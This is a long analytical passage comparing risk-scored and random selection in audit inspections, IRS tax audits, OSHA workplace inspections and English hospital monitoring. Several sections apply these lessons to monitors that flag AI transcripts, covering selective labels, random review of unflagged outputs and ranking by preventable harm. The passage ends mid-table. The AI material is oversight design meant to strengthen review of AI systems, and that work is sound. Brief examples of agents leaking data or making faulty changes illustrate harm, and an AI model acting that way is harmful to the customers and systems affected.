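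Some of these effects can be measured when the regulator publishes enough detail. The six largest firms, which have lower deficiency rates than the rest, accounted for 287 of 791 inspected audits in 2023 and 312 of 803 in 2024. If the six firms and the rest had each kept their 2023 rates, this shift would have lowered the overall rate by about half a percentage point, but the rate fell by seven points. The same calculation for risky and less risky audits would require the risk ratings and the results for each group.

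The published deficiency rates combine audits selected for risk with audits selected at random. The PCAOB warns that its inspection reports are not a "balanced report card". Readers who treat the rates as estimates for all of a firm's audits are projecting from the inspected audits in a way that AS 1105 forbids auditors to do in their own work. A separate rate for the random selections would show far more reliably whether audits had improved, provided that inspectors also chose the areas within each audit in the same way every year.

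But the random share would have to be large enough to measure a trend. If inspectors chose ten audits at random from each of the Big Four, they would expect to find about eight deficient audits among the 40 at a true rate of 20%, and about three at a true rate of 8%. A difference of five could easily be due to chance. With 100 random audits a year, the expected numbers would be 20 and 8, which would be fairly strong evidence of a real change. A handful of random audits may be enough for the PCAOB's purpose, which is to keep firms from predicting which audits it will inspect.

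## Tax audits: risk scores built from random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random to build its risk score, whereas the PCAOB inspects some audits at random to stay unpredictable. Most IRS audits are operational audits, which target returns that look wrong. Through its National Research Program (NRP), the IRS audits a random sample of returns almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports about 780,000 operational audits of individual returns for 2014 and puts random audits at about 2% of all audited returns.

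### The Discriminant Function and the tax gap

The best-known IRS score is the Discriminant Function, or DIF. The IRS keeps the formula secret so taxpayers can't tailor their returns to it, but the general method is public. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes DIF as a modified form of linear discriminant analysis. In the standard form of that method, analysts start with returns whose correct tax auditors have already worked out. They separate the returns that needed a significant correction from those that didn't, then choose a weight for each entry on the form so that the weighted sums of the two groups differ as clearly as possible. The weighted sum for a new return is its score. The IRS fits DIF only to the random audits, and high-scoring returns are more likely to get an operational audit.

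The random audits also supply much of the official estimate of the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The IRS samples some kinds of return more heavily and weights the results to account for each return's chance of selection. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, puts the gap at $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. Newer figures are less reliable. The IRS projected $688 billion for 2021 by assuming that people complied at the same rates as before, and Bloomberg Government's *More IRS Budget Slashing Is Short-Sighted and Doomed to Fail* cites $696 billion for 2022.

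Random selection ensures that every kind of return gets checked, but even line-by-line audits miss some problems. For 2014 to 2016, the audits implied that individuals underreported $145 billion of tax a year. The IRS raised this to $278 billion with a statistical adjustment for what its auditors had missed, so the adjustment makes up nearly half of the published figure. GAO criticized the agency for not investigating why auditors miss so much. In an IRS pilot, two groups of examiners independently reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million. The specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different problems from the examiners who normally do the random audits.

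### What random audits cost, and how the program shrank

Random audits bring in less money than targeted ones. Henderson and colleagues simulated nine years of tax audits, with 600 audits a year. Choosing every audit at random brought in $12.7 million, while choosing at random for two years and then with a predictive model brought in $43.6 million. The difference is about $7,400 for each audit in the last seven years. At that rate, 15,000 random audits a year would bring in about $110 million a year less than targeted ones, and 4,000 would bring in about $30 million less.

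These figures are rough. The simulation picked 600 returns from a pool of about 10,000. The IRS picks about one in 200 from the whole country, and its best candidates are worth more to audit. But it already audits those, so if it gave up random audits, it would use the time on returns further down its list. A line-by-line audit also takes longer than an ordinary one. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small next to a tax gap of hundreds of billions.

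Audits also burden the people selected for them. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) describes these people as "guinea pigs" who often have to pay a tax professional and spend many hours collecting documents. It proposes compensating them when the audit changes nothing, unless there was fraud. In the simulation, 53% of random audits led to less than $200 of extra tax, compared with 37% of audits selected using the model.

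Random audits have uses beyond DIF and the tax gap. Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used them in *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns* to estimate that each dollar spent auditing individuals brings in $3 directly and another $5 to $20 because other people pay more of what they owe.

When the IRS went without random audits, its compliance data became outdated. GAO's *Tax Administration* found that in the early 2000s the agency was still relying on data from the late 1980s. The first National Research Program (NRP) sample, for tax year 2001, covered about 45,000 returns. From 2006 to 2015 the IRS sampled between 12,500 and 14,200 returns a year, then cut the number to 3,400 for 2016 because it was short of resources.

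For tax year 2019, the IRS began using AI models to help choose two new audit samples. It also drew its traditional sample that year, but dropped it afterward. For the first new sample, of 1,500 returns, the models group returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of noncompliance, and the IRS then draws at random from each group. The second consists of 2,500 returns that the models rate as likely to need a large correction. Only the first gives every return a chance of selection, so the official total of 4,000 overstates how much random auditing is left. A fall from 14,200 returns to 1,500 would make margins of error about three times as wide if nothing else changed. Better grouping may narrow them somewhat, but IRS officials told GAO that they expect the tax gap estimate to become more uncertain. To make up for the smaller sample, they are looking at ways to add data from operational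 audits.

GAO's counts stop at tax year 2021, and officials expected the sample to stay at 4,000. The IRS has since lost thousands of auditors. Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows* reports that the agency opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024. Audits of partnerships fell by 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). IRS chief executive Frank Bisignano says technology is helping the agency target audits more efficiently. That technology still has to be trained on recent random audits, which are tempting to cut because they bring in the least money.

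### How a score can stay wrong

Operational audits are a poor substitute for random ones because they reveal underpayment only among the returns the office chose to audit, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 returns from landlords and 1,000 from online sellers, and can audit 100 a year. An old study found that 20% of landlords and 10% of sellers underpaid. The sellers' rate has since risen to 30%, but nobody at the office knows this. Each underpayment is $5,000.

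1. The score ranks landlords first, so the auditors check 100 landlords. They find 20 underpayments and recover $100,000.
2. The analysts update the score. The new audits confirm the 20% rate for landlords. There are no new audits of sellers, so their estimated rate stays at 10%.
3. The next year, the score ranks landlords first again.

The office could have recovered $150,000 by auditing sellers, but it can't tell this from its records. The error in the estimated rate for sellers will grow if their true rate keeps rising while the estimate stays the same. It will also grow if the analysts treat unaudited returns as correct, which is tempting because it gives them 2,000 labelled returns instead of 100. The estimate would then drop to zero, 30 percentage points below the true rate instead of 20.

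Overestimates don't last as long as underestimates, because auditors go where scores are high and stay away from groups with low scores. If only 5% of landlords were underpaying, the first 100 audits would find about five cases, and the office would see that its score was too high and switch to sellers.

If the office used 10 of its 100 audits on randomly chosen sellers, it would expect to find three underpayments, compared with one if the old study were still right. One year of these audits wouldn't be enough to show that the rate had changed, since three or more underpayments would turn up 7% of the time at the old rate. After three years the office would expect nine in 30 audits, and nine or more would turn up only about 0.2% of the time at the old rate. The random audits would cost the office $5,000 a year in revenue if the old study were right. Since it is wrong, the office can bring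 in an extra $50,000 a year by switching all 100 audits to sellers.

### Raising revenue and estimating the tax gap with the same audits

Henderson and colleagues tested whether the IRS could use one set of audits both to find unpaid tax and to estimate the average correction across all returns. They simulated the selection of returns using the random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known. Each year, a selection rule chose 600 returns, and the results became available to it a year later. The rules chose at random for the first two years, then used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict how much extra tax each return would yield. Each rule also had to produce an estimate of the average correction. The researchers repeated the test on 20 different subsets of the data.

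The greedy rule took the 600 returns with the highest predictions. A second rule did the same but made about 10% of its choices at random. An optimistic rule gave a bonus to returns on which the decision trees disagreed, to learn more about them. The researchers' method, adaptive bin sampling, sorts returns into bins by predicted yield, favours the higher bins, and chooses at random within each bin. Each return therefore has a known probability of being selected, which the method uses to weight the results.

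| Selection rule | Revenue over nine years | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits yielding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimistic (best setting) | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Adaptive bins, first setting | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, second setting | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
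| 10% random, estimate from the random part only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling kept 93% to 95% of the greedy rule's revenue, and the real loss could be smaller, because the confidence intervals overlap. Its estimates were almost exactly right on average, but any single estimate could be far off. With the second setting, the estimates' spread was 1.7 times that of estimates from a fully random sample.

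An estimate that is right on average can miss by more than a biased one. The typical miss, which combines the average error and the spread (the square root of the sum of their squares), is about 25% for adaptive bins at the second setting, 19% for the greedy rule, and only about 10% for the rule with 10% random choices and a model-based estimate. Henderson and colleagues still consider model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that their bias will stay small. This is sensible for an official statistic, since a larger sample reduces the spread but may not reduce the bias. An AI company that mainly wants an early warning of change might reasonably use a model-based estimate.

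The greedy rule earned the most, even though the landlord example suggests that selective labels should have hurt it. It started with 1,200 random audits, and its predictions were so noisy that many of its choices looked much like random ones, so it kept collecting useful training data by accident. The researchers warn that this may not happen with a larger population and budget. They also found that adding non-random audits to the training data improved the predictions, so data from selected cases can be useful as long as the model is also trained on cases from the rest of the population.

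### Predicting any error or the amount owed

A score also depends on what analysts train it to predict. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) trained two random forests on the NRP's random audits from 2010 to 2014. One predicted the probability that a taxpayer had understated the tax due by at least $200, and the other predicted the size of the understatement. They simulated auditing the 0.644% of returns that each model scored highest, or about 1.1 million audits a year.

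Only 3.5% of the probability model's audits found no significant error, but they raised just $3.05 billion. The amount model's audits raised $10.22 billion, although 23.3% of them found no significant error. The probability model selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes and concentrated on people with low and middle incomes, whose errors were small but easy to predict. A cruder linear model, closer to the one the IRS has traditionally used, made more mistakes than the probability model but raised twice as much money. An audit manager judged by the share of audits that find something would choose the probability model, even though it raised the least money of the three.

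The amount model's audits also cost more, at $500 million compared with $80 million. When Black and colleagues spent $125 million working down each list, the audits raised $2.2 billion using the amount model and $3.7 billion using the probability model. Ranking returns by each prediction divided by the cost of the audit increased these totals to $21.1 billion and $19.0 billion. This is the same calculation as ranking transcripts by expected harm per hour of reading. But this ranking sent almost all the audits to people on low incomes, because the IRS audits them cheaply by post, while an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest. The totals are probably too high, since they combine the errors found in line-by-line audits with the cost of ordinary ones. Postal audits are also cheap partly because the IRS counts an unanswered letter as an admission of error.

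### Racial disparity and the choice of target

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. For each of 148 million returns for 2014, they calculated

P(Black | first name, surname, neighbourhood) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(neighbourhood | Black)

and scaled the result so that the probabilities of being Black and not being Black added up to 1. The formula assumes that the three clues are independent once race is known, which is unlikely to be strictly true.

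They then estimated audit rates in two ways. Weighting each return by the probability that the taxpayer was Black, or was not, gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. Fitting a straight line between the probability of being Black and the chance of an audit gave a ratio of 4.7. The first method should understate the gap and the second overstate it if certain correlations are positive. The researchers confirmed that these correlations were positive using North Carolina voter records that gave the race of about 2.5 million taxpayers. The true ratio is therefore probably between 2.9 and 4.7.

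Most of the gap came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for low- and middle-income workers. Computers choose most of these audits without using race, so the researchers simulated other ways of choosing them, again using the random audits. They kept the share of claimants audited at its actual level of 1.45%.

| Basis for choosing which EITC claimants to audit | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
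|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted underreported tax of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| True underreported tax of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Counting all underreported tax, instead of only overclaimed credits, reversed the gap in audit rates between Black claimants and others. Elzayn and colleagues also tested whether predicting the size of an error instead of its probability explained the reversal, and found that it did not. Predicting probability instead of dollars increased the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the target was all underreported tax, but reduced it when the target was overclaimed credits.

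The kind of error matters because credits have a maximum ($6,143 for the EITC in 2014) and hidden business income does not. The claimants hiding the most business income were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often claimed a child who didn't qualify under the rules, which don't fit unmarried and complicated families well. Choosing returns only for overclaimed credits therefore picked out claimants with ineligible children and mostly missed those hiding business income. Yet the returns chosen for total underreporting had understated tax by an average of $10,164, compared with $5,952 for those chosen for overclaimed credits.

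Poor data seems to have widened the gap, which was 1.75 percentage points with the predictions but would have been 1.08 with perfect knowledge of who had overclaimed credits. One likely reason is missing information in the birth records that the IRS uses to check whether a claimant is related to a child. The father's name was missing for 54% of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 37% on others. The records are therefore probably less useful for confirming that a Black father qualifies, and the racial gap in audit rates was especially wide among unmarried men who claimed children.

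Changing the target would make the same number of audits cost nearly ten times as much, because an EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 if the return includes substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't. The extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, but an agency with a fixed number of skilled auditors would have to do fewer audits.

### The response of the IRS

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was "deeply concerned" and was considering a broader target than EITC overclaims. By September, the IRS's own research had confirmed the general findings (IRS, 2023). The agency had changed how its risk score used information about where children live and was piloting two other ways of choosing cases. It also promised to cut postal audits of the EITC and similar credits substantially. Treasury's Audit Disparities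 Subcommittee (2024) reported that the IRS now picks the most productive cases as they come in. It used to take a fixed number of returns from each stream of work, even though people who claim the EITC late in the season differ from those who claim early.

The cut in audits would mean fewer Black taxpayers are audited, but it would not by itself make selection among EITC claimants more even. KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates* reports that, before the cut, Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims and faced 43% of EITC audits. Halving the audits would leave that 43% unchanged. Only the pilots, the changes to the score and the new way of picking cases could lower it.

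### Monitors that learn only from flagged transcripts

AI developers will have the landlord problem if reviewers label only the transcripts that a monitor flags. Suppose a monitor flags 500 transcripts in a month and reviewers confirm 100 of them as real problems. The developers retrain the monitor on those labels, and the next month it flags 200, of which reviewers confirm 90. The share of correct flags has risen from 20% to 45%, and the reviewers have less to read. But the developers don't know how many problems the monitor missed in either month, so they can't tell whether its recall rose or fell. Retraining on these labels can reduce false alarms, but the labels include no examples of the kinds of misbehaviour the monitor scores low. Those kinds can change with each new AI model, much as the online sellers' behaviour changed after the old study.

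Reviewing a random share of transcripts would fill that gap, provided that reviewers read them as thoroughly as the flagged ones. Developers should label transcripts that were neither flagged nor read as unknown, not harmless. They could also follow the IRS's pilot with wealthy taxpayers by having specialists independently reread some of the random transcripts to find what the usual reviewers miss.

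The choice of target matters as much for a monitor as it did for the IRS. A monitor trained to predict any violation ignores the size of the harm, as does a queue sorted by probability alone. A monitor trained to predict the size of the harm will flag more doubtful cases, which take longer to read and more often turn out to be harmless. Managers who judge monitors by their share of correct flags will therefore prefer the one trained on any violation. The target also affects whose work reviewers read. Security testers, for example, break many rules harmlessly as part of their job, so a monitor for any violation could repeatedly send reviewers to their transcripts.

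Both tax studies compared targets without new audits, because random audits had already shown what auditors would find on each return. A developer could similarly label a few thousand randomly chosen transcripts by type of violation and harm caused, then compare the queues that different targets would produce before using any of them. Severe harms might be too rare to appear in a sample of that size, but the developer could still measure how much reviewing time each target would take and whose transcripts it would select.

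## Workplace safety inspections: the highest risk and the greatest benefit

A tax audit recovers money that somebody already owes, so the audits that uncover the largest errors are, apart from their cost, the most useful. A safety inspection can't undo an injury, so visiting a dangerous factory is useful only if fewer people get hurt there afterwards. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and inspect less than 1% of them. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared inspecting the workplaces expected to have the most injuries with inspecting those where an inspection was expected to prevent the most injuries.

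### A list and a lottery

From 1999 to 2014 OSHA chose many of the workplaces it inspected through a program called Site-Specific Targeting. Every year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries in the previous calendar year. It put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list and roughly the next 7,000 on a secondary list. The figures were two years old by the time inspectors used them. For every 100 full-time workers, workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries a year that led to time off, lighter duties or a transfer, compared with 2.3 across the private sector.

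Many local offices couldn't inspect their whole list. They entered the number of inspections they could manage, and OSHA's software drew that many workplaces at random. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting 2008 (SST-08)* (2008) required offices to use the software, so inspectors couldn't choose the workplaces themselves.

The lottery made it easier to tell what inspections achieve, because the workplaces OSHA drew differed only by chance from those it didn't. Comparing inspected workplaces with all others would be misleading, since OSHA looks for dangerous ones, which have more injuries. Comparing the same workplace before and after a visit would be misleading too, since a workplace often gets on the list after an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway. From the lists for 2001 to 2010, Johnson and colleagues compared 6,977 cases in which OSHA drew a workplace with 9,164 in which it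 didn't.

In the year of the draw and the four years after it, the workplaces that OSHA drew had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries (those that cause days away from work) than the workplaces it did not draw. This understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the drawn workplaces and eventually visited 28% of the others. Averaged over the five years, the share of workplaces inspected differed between the two groups by about 50 percentage points, so a rough correction doubles the effect to 7%. The researchers' own adjustment gives 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their estimate that this reduction is worth about $125,000 to society, 35 times what the inspection costs OSHA.

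The 2.4 is much less certain than it looks. The 3.5% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval with the same relative width around 2.4 would run from almost zero to nearly five. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, the funder's review, reports that the researchers' pre-specified analysis, which covered four years, found a 3% reduction that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The 0.8 is too low because it is not adjusted for workplaces that were not drawn but that OSHA inspected later.

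Other studies also suggest that inspections reduce injuries, but they disagree about how long the effect lasts. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones and found that injury rates fell by 9.4%. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) studied the same OSHA program using its cut-offs instead of its lottery, and found an improvement only in the calendar year after the inspections. If this result is right, a five-year total of 2.4 is probably too high.

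### Three other ways to choose

Johnson and colleagues then asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections if it had chosen different workplaces from the same lists. They considered three rules for choosing them.

The simplest rule picks the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years. It needs no machine learning.

The second picks the workplaces predicted to have the most injuries over the next five years if OSHA didn't draw them. The researchers predicted injuries with Super Learner, a method that combines several prediction models and gives more weight to those that do well on data held back from training. They trained it on workplaces that OSHA hadn't drawn. The inputs included past injuries, hours worked, industry, earlier inspections and a credit score.

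The third rule picks the workplaces where an inspection would avert the most injuries. This is harder to estimate, because nobody can see how many injuries a workplace drawn for inspection would have had if it had not been drawn, or the reverse. The researchers used a causal forest, a large set of decision trees that sort workplaces into groups. The groups are formed so that the difference in injuries between drawn and undrawn workplaces varies as much as possible from group to group. The estimate for a new workplace comes from the differences in the groups it falls into.

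A flexible model can find patterns that are due only to chance, so the researchers trained both models on a random half of the lottery data and tested them on the other half. In the test half, they took the workplaces that a rule would have chosen and measured how much better those drawn in the lottery did than those not drawn. They repeated this with 250 different splits, then scaled the results up to the full lists.

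| Rule | What someone must estimate | Injuries averted, compared with OSHA's practice |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's practice (injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery) | Nothing | 1 |
| Most injuries in the past four years | Nothing | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | Injuries without an inspection | 2.1 times |
| Most predicted injuries averted | The difference an inspection would make | 2.2 times |

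The rule that needs no model achieves three quarters of the possible gain. This is partly because injuries fluctuate from year to year, so four years of data are more reliable than one. Another likely reason is that OSHA ranked workplaces by injury rate, while the alternatives use the number of injuries. Suppose a plant with 100 workers has 12 injuries a year and one with 1,000 workers has 60. The small plant has twice the injury rate, but a 9% reduction would prevent about one injury a year there and more than five at the large plant. However, the large plant probably takes longer to inspect. The comparison holds the number of inspections fixed, not the hours, so injuries prevented per hour of inspectors' time may increase by much less than a factor of two.

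The difference between 2.1 and 2.2 is too small to take seriously. For the 2007 to 2010 lists, Johnson and colleagues also tested models trained only on data that OSHA would already have had. Targeting by predicted injuries did at least as well as targeting by predicted injuries averted, whichever training data they used. Targeting by predicted injuries prevented between 0.79 and 0.97 serious injuries a year per chosen workplace, and targeting by predicted injuries averted prevented between 0.59 and 0.66, with standard errors of about 0.3.

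The size of the gain also depends on the method. In a 2017 version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues used a different algorithm and estimated that targeting the greatest benefit would avert 66% more injuries. In a 2019 version, they estimated the total at over twice what OSHA achieved. It seems safe to conclude that OSHA could have chosen better, but not that it could have averted exactly twice as many injuries.

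### Why the two orders nearly agreed

Review value is how much harm a review of an item would prevent:

review value = expected harm without a review × share of that harm the review would prevent

Ranking workplaces by predicted injuries gives the same order as ranking them by injuries averted if inspections prevent the same share of injuries everywhere, and the two rankings can stay close even if that share varies. Suppose a factory will have 60 serious injuries over five years and an inspection would prevent 5% of them, while a warehouse will have 20 and an inspection would prevent 12%. The inspector should still go to the factory, because that would prevent 3 injuries instead of 2.4. The order changes only if an inspection would prevent more than three times as large a share of injuries at the warehouse, because the factory has three times as many injuries.

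The near tie at OSHA could therefore mean that workplaces differ much more in danger than in how they respond to inspectors, or that their responses differ a lot but the model couldn't detect it. The second explanation is plausible because the average effect was much smaller than the prediction error. Being drawn for inspection reduced serious injuries by about 0.18 a year on average, while the typical error in predicting a workplace's injuries was about 3.8 a year. Johnson and colleagues could also check the injury predictions against what happened at uninspected workplaces, where the predictions explained about 70% of the variation, but no such check exists for the predicted benefit at a single workplace.

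Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit don't agree this well everywhere. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) examines five datasets from different fields. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more from help on average, so choosing by risk should beat choosing at random. But risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. In one, the STAR dataset, targeting by estimated benefit did significantly better than targeting by risk, although this advantage shrank as the researchers made the estimates more biased. In a further simulation, targeting by benefit did better in every dataset covered, even with biased estimates, but the simulation ranked people using their own outcomes, which nobody knows when choosing whom to help.

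### Untested rules and unreported injuries

OSHA never used any of the three alternative rules, so the results for them are estimates. The researchers had to assume that workplaces outside the lottery would respond to inspections as those in it did. Their injury predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, which is decent evidence for this assumption.

The workplaces that never got on a list are a bigger worry, because all three rules only reorder workplaces that had already reported high injury rates. According to a criticism published by the Center for Progressive Reform, this kind of targeting sends inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that follow the rules but have high injury rates. It also misses firms that underreport injuries and firms whose hazards haven't badly hurt anyone yet. Those firms are in the position of group C in the 90-review example, and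 ranking the list better would not get them inspected.

Employers also supplied the injury counts that the researchers used to measure success. Underreporting only makes the estimates noisier unless inspections change how much firms report. An inspection might lead a firm to keep fuller records, which would hide some of the benefit, or to report less to avoid another visit, which would exaggerate the benefit. When Johnson and colleagues excluded workplaces that OSHA had ever cited for bad records, the estimated effect of being drawn rose from 3.5% to 4.0%. They also found no cluster of workplaces reporting just below the cut-offs. Neither check rules out that some firms report less after an inspection.

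According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026), an average of 59% of establishments failed to file their required yearly injury reports between 2016 and 2020. OSHA couldn't tell which establishments had to file, so it couldn't follow up with those that hadn't. Auditors would call this a completeness problem.

A new rule would also change which firms expect an inspection, and so perhaps how careful they are. The researchers tested this by comparing uninspected workplaces just above and just below the cut-offs. Workplaces just above were about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected, but the uninspected ones on either side went on to have similar numbers of injuries. The researchers conclude that deterrence at uninspected workplaces matters little here. That is reasonable for the old program, in which OSHA didn't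 tell firms they were on the list until an inspector arrived. Firms might react more to a published rule based on four years of injuries, either by improving safety or by hiding injuries. Conversable Economist suggests keeping some randomness in the choice of workplaces, which would also let researchers keep measuring whether inspections work.

### OSHA's targeting since the study

OSHA has not adopted either of the machine-learning rules. It revived Site-Specific Targeting in 2018, and its current directive, *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), still selects workplaces with high reported injury rates in a single year, 2023. A second list covers workplaces whose rates were at least twice the private-sector average in 2022 and rose every year from 2021 to 2023. The study did not prompt this use of several years of data, because a December 2020 directive already drew on three years of reports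 (Insurance Journal, 2020). The second list also looks for rising rates rather than a high four-year average. Some of the workplaces on it will have had two unlucky years in a row and would improve without a visit.

Two of OSHA's other lists are better models for AI review. OSHA draws one random sample from workplaces that reported low injury rates, to check whether the reports are true, and another from workplaces that failed to report. An AI developer could likewise randomly sample transcripts that a monitor scored as safe and sessions whose logs are missing.

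OSHA defends the program by pointing out that its inspections find more violations, and more often find some violation, than other planned inspections outside construction. These figures don't measure how many injuries the inspections prevent. That would be hard to measure now, even though local offices still choose workplaces at random, because the program led to only 652 inspections between April 2023 and December 2024, less than a tenth of the number of random selections in the study. The margin of error would be about three times as wide, too wide to detect an effect of 3.5%.

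In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel acknowledge that "black box" predictions raise concerns about transparency and fairness. Those concerns could justify avoiding the two rules that use machine learning, but they are no reason to avoid counting injuries over four years, which any employer could understand.

### When the orders part for AI outputs

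A workplace inspection prevents a modest share of future injuries. Reviewing an AI output can prevent anywhere from none to all of its harm, so the riskiest output can easily be the wrong one to review. The share prevented depends on the chance that a reviewer recognizes the problem and the fraction of the harm that people can still prevent once they know about it.

Reviewing an output with lower expected harm can prevent more harm. Suppose a monitor is 90% sure that an agent posted a customer list on a public website last week. The harm would be 100 units, so the expected harm is 90. The security team has already taken down the page, warned the customers and removed the agent's permission to publish, so reviewing the transcript would prevent no further harm. Another agent has scheduled a change to the billing system for tonight. The change has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, so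 the expected harm is 20. A reviewer would recognize a faulty change 80% of the time and could cancel it, so a review would prevent an expected 0.2 × 100 × 0.8 = 16 units of harm.

A review can still be useful after harm has occurred. If nobody had responded to the leak, reading the transcript could lead to a fix that prevents the next one. But a fix addresses a type of failure, so once a reviewer has understood one transcript, forty others showing the same failure add little. A queue sorted by risk would put all forty near the top. OSHA avoided some of this waste by removing workplaces from its lists if they had recently had a comprehensive safety inspection. AI developers could group similar transcripts and review a few from each group, with some random checks in case the grouping missed differences.

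Reviewers also gain nothing from reading an output whose error they can't recognize, such as a subtle flaw in research code that only a specialist would notice. The output may still be harmful, so the developers should send it to a specialist or hold back the action. If they dropped it from the queue, the errors that are hardest to recognize would never be examined. They can find out which errors their reviewers miss by seeding the queue with known problems.

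Whether people can undo an action affects when they should check it. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder that the company backs up every night. Blocking the deletion prevents a loss of 50 units if nobody would otherwise notice, but only 2 if someone would restore the folder the next day. An email to a customer can't be recalled, so blocking a harmful one prevents nearly all of the harm, even compared with checking it the next day. Reviewers who approve actions in advance should therefore concentrate on irreversible ones and leave the rest for later, provided that someone checks those while they can still be undone.

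Developers could measure the value of human review the way OSHA's lottery measured the value of inspections. If a monitor flags 500 transcripts and people can read only 200, developers could choose some of the 200 at random from transcripts with similar scores, then compare how much harm follows in the read and unread groups. They would lose little by doing this, since 300 transcripts would go unread anyway. This might work for common problems such as faulty code. It won't work for rare disasters, because the OSHA study could only just detect an average effect with over 16,000 cases and between four and five serious injuries a year in each.

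For severe harms, developers will have to estimate the parts of review value separately, though *Risk Is Not Review Value* has tried the idea on AI answers. Some of those parts are easier to find out for an AI output than for a factory, because a company's systems can usually show whether an action has taken effect, whether a backup exists and whether someone has already responded. These facts should change the order of a queue that mixes finished and pending actions. Sorting by expected harm is enough when all the actions are pending, reviewers can cancel them, and reviewers recognize problems in them about equally well.

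## Hospital and restaurant inspections: risk scores tested against inspection results

To test whether a risk score works, an inspectorate needs results from places with low scores as well as high ones. England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), got such results between 2013 and 2015 because it had promised to inspect every hospital trust (a public body that runs one or more hospitals) whatever its score. Chicago's health department had them for restaurants because it used its score to decide when to inspect each restaurant, not whether to.

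### How Intelligent Monitoring scored hospitals

Between 2005 and 2009, hundreds of patients died needlessly at the Mid Staffordshire trust. According to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, a public inquiry concluded in 2013 that the Care Quality Commission (CQC) had to monitor hospitals by risk, and the CQC responded with a tool called Intelligent Monitoring. The CQC had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 30,000 providers of health and social care.

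Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring?*, describe how the tool worked. It used about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, whistle-blowers' reports, surveys of staff and patients, and the share of staff who had a flu vaccination. On each indicator a trust got 0 points for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk and 2 for elevated risk, usually according to how far it was from the average or from a target. The risk score was the trust's total as a percentage of the worst possible total:

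risk score = points / (2 × number of indicators that apply to the trust)

A trust with 150 indicators, nine of them at "risk" and three at "elevated risk", scored 15 points out of a possible 300, or 5%. The CQC sorted trusts into six bands. Band 1, the riskiest, began at 7%, and band 6 covered everything below 2.5%. A score of 5% put a trust in band 3.

### The test against 103 inspections

Griffiths and colleagues compared the scores with the results of 103 inspections at 90 trusts, a little over half of the hospital trusts in England. Large teams of inspectors and clinicians had visited each trust and rated it Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate. For each inspection, the researchers used the last score published before it began. They ignored the CQC's manual changes, such as moving trusts already known to be failing into band 1, because these would have made the tool look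 more predictive than it was.

| Bands before the inspection | Inspections | Result counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 50 | Requires improvement or Inadequate | 39 | 78% |
| 4 to 6 | 53 | Requires improvement or Inadequate | 43 | 81% |
| 1 | 27 | Inadequate | 6 | 22% |
| 2 to 6 | 76 | Inadequate | 7 | 9% |

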